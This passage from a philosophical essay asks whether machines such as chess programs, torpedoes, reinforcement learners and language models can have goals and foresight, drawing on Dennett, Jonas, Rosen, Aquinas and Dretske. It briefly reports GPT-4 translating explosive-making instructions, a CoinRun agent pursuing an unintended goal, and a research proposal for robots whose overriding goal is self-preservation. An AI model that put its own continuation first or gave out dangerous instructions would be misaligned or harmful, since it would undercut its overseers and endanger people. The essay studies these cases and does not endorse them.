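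Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought the definitions in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that they count a perfectly still object as "behaving" if the things around it move. He also complained that the paper never defined "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. A car with a jammed accelerator, for example, supplies its own energy and ends up against a wall, in a definite spatial relation to it, but hardly anyone would call the wall its goal. Taylor doubted that an observer could identify any machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

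Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year with their own example of a car, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. The car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human or mechanical sensors and controls were steering it.

The example helps against part of Taylor's objection. If someone moves the wall, the jammed car keeps going straight, but if the man runs into a side street, the pursuing car turns after him. An observer can therefore find out what the car is pursuing by changing the surroundings and watching, without asking its builder. The example helps less with human purposes. The driver wants to hit the man, whereas the steering mechanism chases him because somebody installed and aimed it, and watching the car turn won't settle whether that difference matters.

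They also objected that Taylor had offered no account of purpose himself, and he then supplied one. In his account, behaviour is purposive when it comes from a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about, though neither has to be conscious. This covers a case that is awkward for the 1943 paper, in which an explorer searches for a city that never existed. She can't receive signals from the city or end up in any relation to it, but her search still has a purpose. Taylor's account raises the question of what a machine would need in order to have beliefs and desires.

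### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett gave the best-known answer in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), which distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one works from its material state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, as when a person expects an alarm clock to ring at the time she set. From the intentional stance, one treats it as having beliefs and goals, and expects it to do whatever would best serve those goals if the beliefs were true. A person playing against a chess program takes the intentional stance when she assumes that it "wants" to win and "knows" that her queen is undefended, since she could never work out its next move from the currents in its circuits.

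People can take the stance towards anything, so Dennett needed to explain why this isn't just a convenient way of talking. His example was a lectern, which could be said to believe that it is already in the best place and to want to stay there. This predicts the lectern's behaviour perfectly, but everyone already knew that it would stay put. He therefore required that the stance predict behaviour reliably in a wide range of circumstances, and that no simpler method predict it as well. The chess program meets both conditions, but the lectern fails the second.

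He also held that the patterns visible from this stance are real. He imagined Martians who could predict the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's office, including the exact motions of her fingers and lips as she ordered some shares. If they had no notion of beliefs and goals, they would miss a fact about the world, which is that countless other motions would have placed the same order. For Dennett, a system that is predictable from this stance really has beliefs and goals, and it needs no further inner ingredient to have them.

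Block's stored-conversation machine is a problem for this position. Someone who treated it as a person with Aunt Bertha's opinions would predict its replies very well, even though it only looks them up. Anyone who excludes the machine because of how it produces its replies must accept that successful prediction isn't quite enough.

### Whether the checkers program decides

James Moor's *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) distinguishes two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense, a person decides just by ending up with one option, as when she picks any card for a magician. In the broad sense, deciding includes the process of investigating the options, weighing them and choosing on that basis. Sceptics who say that computers "decide" only in the way a tossed coin does accept that computers decide in the narrow sense but not in the broad one.

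Moor answered with the example of Samuel's checkers program, which searched and evaluated possible moves before choosing one. He called this "a paradigm of decision making". The program's use of a weighted sum to evaluate positions doesn't count against this, since a person could choose her moves with the same sum, only more slowly. Moor repeated the exaggerated story that the program had beaten a champion, but his argument depends on how the program chose its moves, so it would also apply to a weaker player.

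Moor rejected two further objections. The first is that decisions must be conscious. He replied that people make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else, so consciousness can't be essential. The second is that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do it. Moor thought this confuses the authority to decide with the ability to decide. Many people would be able to make a US president's decisions, but only the president has the authority, which voters gave her. The country uses her to make decisions, but she still makes them. By the same reasoning, a programmer can give a machine its task and its authority without making its decisions.

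Moor knew how Samuel's program chose its moves, but investigators seldom know as much about an animal or a trained network. Two groups of researchers have since proposed tests that change the situation to see whether the behaviour changes with it.

### If actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper uses the example of a rock blocking a pipe to show that doing the right thing isn't enough to make something an agent. A rock of just the right size can block the pipe as well as any valve, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to make a profit is different, because it would probably set another price if it learned that its customers had become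 more sensitive to price.

Their worked example is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. It starts in the middle and tries to go left or right. With probability $p = 0.75$ it goes the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.$$

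If it aims left, the chance is 0.30, so it should aim right. An experimenter now changes $p$ or $q$ and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change.

| Chance of going the chosen way ($p$) | Chance that the cheese is on the right ($q$) | Cheese if it aims right | Cheese if it aims left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
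| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

In the third row the cheese is still probably on the right, but the ice now usually carries the mouse the wrong way, so the mouse does best by aiming left. A creature that had only acquired the habit of running right, or towards the smell of cheese, wouldn't switch.

The test also separates goals from means. If the experimenter makes the cheese equally likely to turn up wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The model contains nothing that the cheese could be a means to, so Kenton and colleagues label the cheese as the goal. They also check that moving the cheese no longer affects the mouse's choice when that choice has no effect on where the mouse goes. A system that still responded would have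 some reason other than what its choice could achieve.

In the earlier two-move chess example, the program played B because one reply to A led to −4. If a rule change makes that reply illegal, A is worth +9 and the program plays A, provided that it has the new rules. Shannon's dictionary would still print B. The proviso is debatable because someone has to edit the program's list of legal moves, which could be described either as informing the program of a change, as one might tell a human player, or as redesigning it.

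The same issue arises with a thermostat if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, making it colder, so by this test the thermostat isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, and they remark that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Training would have produced a different policy in a different world, but the policy is fixed once training ends. The agent is therefore the training process together with the policy it produces, and the finished policy generally isn't an agent by itself.

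This gives the idea of borrowed foresight a definite meaning that doesn't depend on who gets the credit for a machine. If its estimates were frozen, the Q-learning agent that took a long detour around a bad square would keep taking that detour after someone moved the square elsewhere, because it adapted during training. A program that searches with an up-to-date world model adapts by itself when it chooses. So the builder of the Q-learning agent may have a claim on its apparent foresight that the builder of the search program lacks, even if the same person built both.

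The answer depends on how the investigator describes the system. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learner with two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of this learner contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains one. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) shows that even two versions of essentially the same model can give different results. The mouse's situation can be written with or without separate variables for the rules that govern the ice, the cheese and the mouse's choice, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version with the separate variables. There is therefore no single correct count of agents, but this does not undermine the experiment, because whether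 the mouse changes direction does not depend on how the system is described.

### If the outcome were already guaranteed

The other test identifies what a particular action is for. Suppose a woman waters her plants, but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Then she intends to make them grow. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends to cause an outcome $o$ by an action $a$ if some other action $a'$ would become at least as good for the agent as $a$ if it were guaranteed to cause $o$ too.

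In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob and the garage 30, so burning it brings him 70 and leaving it alone brings him 0. If he were going to receive the payout anyway, he would leave the garage alone, because that would be worth 100 rather than 70, so he intended to get the payout. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0 and he would still start the fire, so destroying the car wasn't his reason, even though he knew the fire would do it.

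People often act for several reasons at once, so the full definition of intention uses the smallest sets of outcomes that would change the choice if they were guaranteed whatever the person did. An outcome is intended if it belongs to one of these sets. Suppose Alice gives 100 to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and each benefit is worth 60 to her. Giving is worth 180 − 100 = 80. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth 60, so she would still give. If any two were guaranteed, keeping it would be worth 120, so she wouldn't. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intended all three. She didn't intend to get the charity's newsletter, which she doesn't care about, because it belongs to none of these sets.

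These calculations require knowing the agent's values and beliefs. Because the beliefs of artificial systems are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version, in which the investigator fixes an outcome and watches whether the system acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the system responds optimally to every change and alters its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

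They apply the behavioural version to experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Researchers trained one system on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they later put the coin directly in front of the system, it ran on to the end of the level, so the goal of getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. A system trained with coins in varied places went for the coin wherever it was. The first result, like Wiener's war-game machine, is hard to reconcile with Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions. The designers may have caused the system to head for the right-hand wall, but they wanted it to get the coin.

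Ward and colleagues also tried GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana" and explained that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and once the user had said "monkey" it moved on to "banana". In a simpler version of the game, it stopped hinting when the user had already mentioned a banana, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple. These adjustments happened within a conversation, without further training. So a language model with frozen weights can still adapt to what it reads, unlike the frozen Q-learning agent. It might therefore be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test without help from its training process.

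A tester could use the method on the agent that proposed converting a shop's old orders before correcting the date format, by telling it that the old orders will stay readable whatever it does. If the agent then skips the conversion, that is evidence that its purpose was to keep the orders readable. If it converts them anyway, it may only have been following a familiar routine.

Such evidence can easily mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A mechanical reading is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, since it stopped once the user already had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the tester changed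 more than the outcome she meant to fix. They also say it is unclear how far language models meet an assumption their proof depends on, that the system acts well under every change.

### Whose goal it is

GPT-4 steered the conversation towards "banana" because researchers had told it to. The guarantee test gives the same result whether a system chose its goal, received it in an instruction or had it built in at the factory. A critic can therefore accept every experiment and still say that the experiments show only when talking about goals predicts behaviour well, not whose goals they are. Nahas, drawing on the continental philosophers who attacked cybernetics in the mid-twentieth century, argues that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can attribute it. Hans Jonas also attacked the 1943 paper, arguing that its machines have no needs.

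Kenton and colleagues' algorithm has a technical version of this difficulty. When they model a robot that helps a human and shares her goal exactly, the algorithm assigns all the decisions to one agent. They regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it, but it shows that their present method cannot distinguish a helper from the person it helps when both have the same goal.

Defenders of the predicting system can reply that no further fact is needed. Two torpedoes with identical steering, one built in a naval factory and the other assembled by a freak accident in a scrapyard, would turn the same way in response to every movement of every ship. Anyone who insists that only one of them is really pursuing its target, or that neither is, needs to say what difference this makes to what the torpedoes do. Their origins matter for deciding whom to blame for a sinking, but not for explaining how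 they found the ship. People didn't choose all their starting goals either, as Dennett emphasised when he described evolution as a designer.

This reply is more convincing about foresight than about goals. A shipowner chooses the port, and the navigator works out that the direct route crosses a reef at low tide. Choosing the port doesn't mean that the owner foresaw the reef. Similarly, a programmer can supply the goal of checkmate while the program does the foreseeing, so showing that the goal is borrowed doesn't show that the foresight is. But the navigator could drown if the ship struck the reef, so someone who thinks that foresight requires a stake in the future can accept that the navigator foresaw the reef and still deny that the program foresees anything.

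## The view that only a being with needs can have foresight

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the best-known case that machines cannot have purposes. In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), he attacked the claim by Rosenblueth and colleagues that a target-seeking torpedo is intrinsically purposeful. Jonas argued that the torpedo pursues nothing, because no outcome is good or bad for it.

His argument was about purpose, but it also applies to foresight. Foresight involves a choice, and it is hard to see how a system could choose if no future were any better for it than another. On this view, a chess program that predicts checkmate is like a tide table, in that its prediction may be accurate but only the person using it has a reason to care.

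### Jonas's arguments against the torpedo

Jonas argued that when a machine misses its goal, the goal is really ours. If a torpedo's steering jams and it runs into a sandbank, the crew has failed to hit a ship, but nothing has gone wrong for the torpedo. A hawk that misses a pigeon, by contrast, goes hungry. In *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, the theoretical biologists Soto-Astorga and Letelier make a similar point about current AI. They write that an error presupposes a norm inside the system, which for an organism is keeping its own organisation intact. They think AI systems have no such norm, which implies that a language model can mislead its users but can't make a mistake of its own.

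The CoinRun experiment complicates this argument. The system ran past the coin its designers wanted it to collect and headed for the end of the level. If a locked gate had stopped it, it would have missed a goal that no person meant it to have. Jonas could still say that missing this goal would leave the system no worse off.

The 1943 paper defines purposeful behaviour by a "final condition", and he also objected that every physical process has one. Clocks run down, hot stones cool, and any system left to itself eventually reaches equilibrium. If reaching a final condition meant having a goal, everything would have the goal of running down. The paper requires an object to supply its own energy, which excludes the stone but not a torch whose battery goes flat.

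The objection exposes a weakness in the definition, but it doesn't affect the tests that later researchers proposed. A ball in a smooth bowl always ends up at the bottom, but if the bowl has a dent halfway down, the ball may get stuck there. A chess program, by contrast, looks for another route to checkmate when one is blocked.

Jonas then looked for the purpose in the torpedo's parts. A receiver picks up sound from the ship, a motor turns the rudder, and a circuit connects them, but none of these is trying to sink anything. This argument is weak on its own, because no nerve cell in a sailor's brain is trying to sink anything either. Jonas needs a reason to treat the sailor as more than a set of connected parts.

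He also compared the steering mechanism with a human pilot. The torpedo could follow exactly the same path under either, but with a pilot, the purpose clearly belongs to the pilot. If he left, his purpose would go with him, and only a hull and a motor would remain.

### Does the pilot prove anything?

Removing the pilot shows that the pursuit depended on him. But if an engineer removes the steering mechanism from an automatic torpedo, that torpedo also stops chasing ships, and if she fits the mechanism to another torpedo, that one starts chasing them. Jonas would deny that a purpose moved with the mechanism, but he can't base that denial on the mechanism being removable, because the pilot is removable too.

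The pilot and the mechanism still differ, though. On shore, the pilot may still want the ship sunk and try to sink it some other way, or he may decide he would rather go home. The mechanism does nothing once it is put away in a toolbox. The pilot's purpose outlasts this job and competes with other things he wants, which is a good reason to call it his own. But a more elaborate machine might also carry a goal from one body to another and weigh it against other goals. And a being can have a purpose without being able to leave its task. An adult tapeworm can't leave its host to do something else, yet Jonas would count it as acting for itself.

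The pilot argument illustrates Jonas's conclusion but doesn't prove it. Someone who already thinks that machines lack purposes will conclude that removing the pilot removes the purpose, while someone who thinks purpose lies in the steering will conclude that removing the mechanism does. Jonas has to explain why the pilot and the tapeworm differ in kind from the mechanism.

### Serving a purpose and having one

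His explanation starts from the distinction between serving a purpose and having one. A hammer serves the carpenter's purpose but has none of its own. A sheepdog serves the shepherd's purpose and also has its own, such as getting food. Jonas thought that Rosenblueth and colleagues had confused serving a purpose with having one, and that the torpedo only serves a purpose.

Unlike the torpedo, the sheepdog has needs. A stone remains the same stone by keeping the same material, but an organism has to keep replacing its material while preserving its form. *Projection or encounter?* (Hverven and Netland, 2021) explains that Jonas therefore regards an organism's unity as something it achieves by its own activity. A torpedo can lie in a store for ten years and still be a torpedo, but an animal is dead once its metabolism stops for good. Dried seeds and tardigrades blur this contrast because they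 can almost stop their metabolism and later revive, but most organisms can't. Jonas concludes that an organism is concerned with its own existence, though concern in his sense need not be conscious.

This account also gives him an alternative to final conditions. The torpedo's task ends when it hits the ship, but an organism's goal is to keep a process going, so that goal is never finished. Hverven and Netland point out that if the goal were a static end state, death would be the purpose of life.

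Need also connects living things to the future. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas pairs perception with desire. Perception presents food to an animal as distant, while desire presents the meal as still to come. An animal that can keep wanting food it doesn't yet have can keep up a long chase. A sapling also has needs but presumably doesn't represent next spring, so need can't be enough for foresight, though on this view it is necessary.

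### How anyone could know that a cell strives

Many scientists would deny that cells have purposes. In Hverven and Netland's reconstruction, Jonas replies that modern science left purpose out of its explanations as a rule of method and never discovered that purpose was absent. He adds that anyone who argues that purposes don't exist is trying to convince people, which is itself a purpose. He also argues that because humans evolved from other organisms, it would be surprising if purpose had appeared only in humans.

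The point about method removes an objection but provides no evidence. The point about arguing holds for people but not for bacteria. Evolution gives some reason to doubt that human purposes are unique, but a trait can evolve gradually without every ancestor having had a little of it. Birds, for example, descend from single cells that had nothing like wings.

Jonas relies on metabolism to fill this gap. The philosopher Renaud Barbaras objects that an exchange of matter, seen from outside, reveals no striving, so Jonas must be projecting onto the cell what he feels in himself. Hverven and Netland reply that Jonas starts from people's encounters with living things rather than from chemistry. For example, a person who finds a lizard by the road may tickle it with a stalk of grass to see if it is alive, and someone who has planted a sapling watches for growth. Projection would also require people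 to know their own minds first, but Jonas says in a 1969 essay that they come to know them only through acquaintance with other minds.

Hverven and Netland admit that other passages in Jonas support Barbaras's reading. Another difficulty is that a robot lizard could also move when tickled. Hverven and Netland accept that first impressions can be wrong and say that closer scrutiny usually corrects them, but then someone has to say what to look for. It can't be likeness to human beings, because they already think Jonas relies on that too heavily, and a language model's conversation is much more like human behaviour than a sapling's growth is.

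Metabolism alone seems too weak a test for having needs, because a candle flame also keeps its form while matter and energy pass through it. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore adds adaptivity as a requirement, meaning that the system regulates its interactions with its surroundings to keep itself going. Unlike a flame, a bacterium does this when it swims towards sugar. This requirement makes the criterion more plausible for organisms, but it also gives engineers a property they could try to build into a machine.

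### Rosen's anticipatory systems

Robert Rosen's work is a common source for this view, but he defines an anticipatory system without mentioning need, as one that uses a predictive model to control its present behaviour. He adds in his preface that he is interested in such behaviour however the model came about and whether or not it is any good. By this definition a chess program is anticipatory, even though a programmer wrote its model.

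Rosen wanted to solve a puzzle about causes. Strictly, an anticipatory system is one whose present changes depend on future circumstances, and science excludes such systems because effects don't come before their causes. A predictive model avoids the problem because it exists now and can stand in for what is to come. But running the model has to give the same result as waiting. In the notation of Soto-Astorga and Letelier, slightly simplified,

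$$\varepsilon(T(b)) = \tilde{T}(\varepsilon(b)).$$

Here $b$ is the present state of the world, $T$ is the change it undergoes over some period, $\varepsilon$ translates a state of the world into the model's terms, and $\tilde{T}$ is the change the model calculates. Suppose the water in a harbour is 3 metres deep and falling by half a metre an hour. A harbour master can wait two hours and read 2 metres on the gauge, or read 3 metres now and subtract 1. The answers agree, but the subtraction takes a second and leaves her time to move the boats.

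Soto-Astorga and Letelier bring need into their account by also requiring the model to preserve something about the system, such as its organisation. In her preface to the second edition of Rosen's book (2012), his daughter Judith similarly writes that every organism begins with a value for health, which guides its metabolism and repair.

Soto-Astorga and Letelier conclude that language models and other current AI systems are merely reactive, because their future states follow from past states and a set of parameters. The same argument seems to make living cells merely reactive too. Soto-Astorga and Letelier rule out the future affecting the present, so a cell's next state also depends on its present state, including the state of any model inside it.

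Their other argument is that a language model contains only a statistical summary of past correlations, with no dynamics of its own that run ahead of the world. Yet they also describe an organism's behaviour with a table of probabilities linking signals to actions, and say this table is only an observer's description of the underlying processes. The same could be true of a language model, since its probabilities are the output of a long computation. They respond that no computation can match the world's dynamics physically, because the same program can run on different materials. But the harbour master can subtract equally well with a pencil or on her fingers, and either way she knows to move the boats.

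Proponents of this view are more convincing when they say that organisms help to make the world they predict. Early bacteria released oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life around them, and later organisms came to depend on it. But an AI agent that converts a shop's old orders also changes the records it will read an hour later, which counts against their claim that a reactive system can only respond to the inputs it receives.

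### Jaeger and Seth on artificial agents

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argues in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024) that AI "agents" are algorithms that only imitate agency. He thinks organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas an algorithm gets its target from outside. An organism's body and its handling of symbols are inseparable, but engineers keep software as independent of hardware as they can. Organisms also live in what he calls a large world, where most problems are ill-defined, while algorithms work in a small world, where someone has already defined the problem.

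The last contrast applies to chess, whose rules define every legal move. It applies less well to the shop-repairing agent, because nobody told the agent that the old orders might become unreadable. Jaeger could answer that the agent still works with a fixed set of tokens, but people also discuss ill-defined problems using a fixed alphabet. His point about self-manufacture is harder to answer, because a language model does not build or repair the chips it runs on.

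The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a related argument in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), though his main subject is consciousness. He argues that brains make predictions above all to regulate the body and keep it alive, and that this connects the mind to metabolism. A computer's predictions have no such role. But Seth accepts that machines could be intelligent without being conscious. His argument better supports the claim that nothing matters to a program than the claim that a program can't look ahead.

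### Acting for a need not felt now

Psychologists who study animals connect foresight with need in almost the opposite way. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, named after the psychologist Doris Bischof-Köhler, only humans can act for a need they don't feel now. A hungry ape that makes a tool to reach food is serving its present hunger, but a person who has just eaten can still shop for tomorrow's breakfast. An experimenter therefore has to rule out a present need before crediting an animal with foresight.

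Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues tested scrub-jays, members of the crow family that hide food, in *Planning for the Future by Western Scrub-Jays* (2007). Over six days, each jay alternated mornings between two compartments. It always got breakfast in one and never in the other. In the evenings the researchers gave the jays powdered pine nuts, which they could eat but not hide. One evening they unexpectedly provided whole nuts and a hiding tray in each compartment. The jays hid about three times as many nuts in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast. They had never had a chance to hide food there, so past rewards for doing so can't explain the choice.

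However, the jays may have had some appetite that evening, or they may have associated one compartment with hunger and so hidden more food there. Sérgio Correia, Anthony Dickinson and Nicola Clayton addressed the first possibility the same year. An animal that has just eaten a lot of one food usually prefers another, so they let some jays eat their fill of one food before hiding food, and of a different food before coming back for it. At first the jays hid what they wanted at that moment, but on later trials they favoured what they would want on their return.

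These experiments don't fit Jonas's view neatly. The jays have needs, but the best evidence for their foresight is that they chose against what they wanted at the time. If a bird can act on a need it only predicts, feeling the need isn't what makes the choice foresighted. A defender of Jonas can reply that the bird, unlike a chess program, will be hungry tomorrow.

### Machines that look after themselves

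If foresight requires needs, engineers could try to build machines that have them. In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, called tortoises, that returned to a lit hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. They had something like hunger but no foresight, since they responded only to their current charge. A robot that calculates that its battery won't last for a longer trip, and turns back early, has something like both hunger and foresight.

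Jonas could say that even this robot only serves its owner's purpose. Someone can recharge a robot after its battery goes flat, but no one can revive an animal that has starved to death. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio tried to narrow this gap in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019). They asked whose goals an intelligent machine achieves, and proposed machines with an overriding goal of their own, self-preservation. These robots would have soft, vulnerable bodies with many sensors, and would judge events by their effect on the body. Man and Damasio suggested that under certain conditions such machines might have an equivalent of feelings.

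With Hartmut Neven of Google, they later tested a much simpler version in *Need Is All You Need* (2022). Their neural network classified images such as handwritten digits, and its classifications could change how fast it learned, so it had to recognise images correctly to keep itself in working order. When they kept changing which labels went with which images, this network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

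The experiment shows that a kind of vulnerability can be useful to a learning system, but not that anything mattered to the network, since the designers decided what would count as harm and could have removed the rule. Jonas's followers can consistently deny that a machine has foresight until one really does produce and repair its own body, but they then concede that being artificial isn't the obstacle.

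Jonas's view also has an odd consequence for foresight. Two robots could run the same planning program and turn back at the same point because both predict that they will run out of power. If one has a body that continually rebuilds itself and the other has a spare battery at the depot, Jonas's view implies that only the first could have foreseen the problem, although both made the same calculation.

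### Why a future matters and who foresees it

The two robots suggest that need explains why a future matters to someone, not whether they can foresee it. Suppose a ship's navigator works from an office on shore, has already resigned, and doesn't care what happens to the ship. She can still foresee that its route will cross a reef.

A defender can say that she is a living being with other needs, but those needs have nothing to do with the reef, so it is unclear how they help her foresee it. People also plan for futures in which they will have no needs, as a dying woman does when she makes a will. Jonas could reply that she is concerned for her children. But the more he widens need to include such concern, the less it depends on metabolism, and he excluded machines because they lack metabolism.

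His best answer is that needs determine which predictions are worth making. The navigator could try to predict how many waves will hit the bow, but she looks for reefs because ships sink and sailors drown. A being to whom nothing mattered would have no reason of its own to predict one thing rather than another. This seems right, and Shannon did have to build a score for checkmate into his design. But once the program has that score, it can work out which moves lead to checkmate without caring whether it wins.

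## Whether a goal given by someone else can be one's own

Everyone in the dispute accepts that a chess program gets its goal from its programmer, but they disagree about whether the goal can still be the program's own.

People get goals from outside too. A girl may want to become a doctor because her parents always hoped she would, and she didn't choose to want food when she's hungry. Anyone who thinks a program's goal can't be its own because someone else gave it that goal has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to her.

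### The archer and the arrow

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argued that things without intelligence can only get their goals from outside. Weigel (2024), in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way*, sets out the argument, the last of Aquinas's five arguments for God's existence. Aquinas reasons that natural things without intelligence regularly act in ways that lead to good results, so they must tend towards those results rather than reach them by chance. But he holds that a thing without intelligence tends towards a goal only if something intelligent directs it, as an archer directs an arrow. He concludes that an intelligent being, God, directs all natural things.

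As Weigel notes, the Fifth Way states the premise about the archer without arguing for it. Aquinas gives a reason in *Question Twenty-Two* of his *Disputed Questions on Truth*, where he says that nobody can direct a thing to an end without knowing the end. A man walking to a town can direct himself because he knows where he is going, but an arrow has no knowledge of its target, so someone else has to aim it.

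Aquinas then contrasts the arrow with a falling stone. The archer pushes the arrow without changing what it is, but God gave the stone heaviness, the inner tendency that makes it fall in Aquinas's physics. He therefore says that natural things, in a way, go to their ends themselves and are not merely led there. Barnes (2012), in *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas*, describes this as a balance between two principles that seem opposed: natures work from within, and things without knowledge need direction from outside.

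So even for Aquinas, a tendency can come from someone else and still belong to the thing that has it. A torpedo's steering is more like a stone's heaviness than the push an archer gives an arrow, because engineers build it in and the torpedo then turns by itself. Aquinas considers an objection, which he traces to Plato, that a man looking for a runaway slave he couldn't recognise wouldn't know when he had found him. He answers that only something that directs itself needs to know when it has arrived. A chess program does represent its goal and check whether it has reached checkmate, though Aquinas would deny that it knows anything, since he thought purely material things can't have knowledge.

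Charles Darwin gave people a reason to doubt the archer premise. According to an essay in VQR, the design argument survived David Hume's criticisms in the eighteenth century because nobody had a better explanation of organs such as the eye. Darwin supplied one in 1859. Organisms vary and produce more offspring than can survive, and those with useful variations tend to leave more descendants. A plant's roots can therefore grow down towards water for a good reason that nobody had in mind. Either the roots have a goal that no one gave them, or they only seem to have one. Modern philosophers have had a similar argument about people.

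### Derived and original intentionality

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for aboutness. Goals have it because a goal is about the state that someone is trying to bring about. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The philosopher John Searle holds that any intentionality in a computer is also derived, whereas a person's thought about milk has original intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation or intention.

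Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, uses an encyclopedia to introduce the distinction, which the philosopher John Haugeland had also discussed. The encyclopedia contains information about the world only because people made it for their own use. If they load it into a computer that answers questions, a naive user may think she is talking to someone, but the computer is still a tool. A chess program has states that are about the board, and even a goal of its own in some sense, yet it still seems to be only a tool or a toy. Dennett says that this line of thought is persuasive but isn't really an argument. He has a point, because it leaves out what a machine would need to stop being like the encyclopedia.

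His own example was an American vending machine that accepts quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the machine into a state that one could describe as meaning "this is a quarter". A metal slug of the right size and weight produces the same state, and people call that a mistake. Nothing in the machine makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and slugs. Accepting a slug counts as an error because the machine's designers and owners wanted quarters.

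Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where a standard vending machine cannot distinguish quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from American quarters. If a soft-drink company there picks the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, the state it enters when it accepts a coin now means "this is a quarter-balboa", and American quarters now count as slugs, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett says that if the machine had arrived by accident, its state would have meant nothing when it accepted its first coin, but its new owners might quickly have given it a use.

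The example works better for coin detectors, which have no goal beyond what their owners want from them, than for a chess program. If a Panamanian buyer wants to play the version of chess in which the aim is to lose, the program will keep searching for ways to win until she changes how it scores positions. She can reinterpret its states, perhaps reading the pieces as companies in a takeover battle with identical rules, but she can't redirect its search just by wanting something else. So a program's goal depends less on its users than the meaning of a coin detector's state does, even if both came from a designer.

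### Whether learning makes a meaning one's own

Searle, Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske all accepted Dennett's account of the vending machine but denied that it applied to human beings. Dretske's proposal about where original intentionality comes from was the most interesting, because it would let some machines have it.

Dretske gives the example of a doorbell that rings because of a short circuit. The ring doesn't indicate that anyone is pressing the button, but people still call it a false alarm because they installed the bell to signal visitors. Dretske calls this purpose an assigned function. He wanted to find functions that don't depend on anyone assigning them, so that an animal could be wrong by a standard of its own.

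Dretske thought that learning could give a system's internal states functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions. Suppose a rat learns that a click means food, and a state in its brain that responds to clicks comes to control when it runs to the food tray. The state acquired this function during the rat's own life because clicks had gone with food. When a stray click sends the rat to an empty tray, the state has misrepresented something, and we can explain why without referring to an experimenter's intentions. Dretske wrote to Dennett that people could in principle build a machine that acquired original intentionality, but not one that already had it when they finished building it.

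By this standard, a hand-written chess program's intentionality is only derived, while Samuel's checkers program may have acquired some of its own when it learned which features of a position mattered.

Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period in which a state acquires its meaning and the period in which it can be mistaken, and he questioned whether there is one. A trained neural network has something like this line, because its developers stop changing the weights and release it. But they may have stopped because they ran out of money, and it would be strange if their budget determined what the network's states mean.

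Dennett raised a different problem with the example of a newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest and so removes its rivals for food. The chick hasn't learned to do this, so on Dretske's proposal nothing in it could represent the eggs as rivals. Dretske accepted this and denied that any beliefs are innate. Dennett replied that natural selection is also a process of trial and error. If trial and error during one animal's life can give its states a function, the same process over many generations should be able to give functions to innate states.

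In reinforcement learning, a designer chooses the reward, so she may seem to have assigned the machine's functions. But if that excludes the machine under Dretske's proposal, it also excludes the rat. The rat didn't choose its rewards either, since natural selection made food pleasant to hungry rats.

### The robot that guards its sleeping owner

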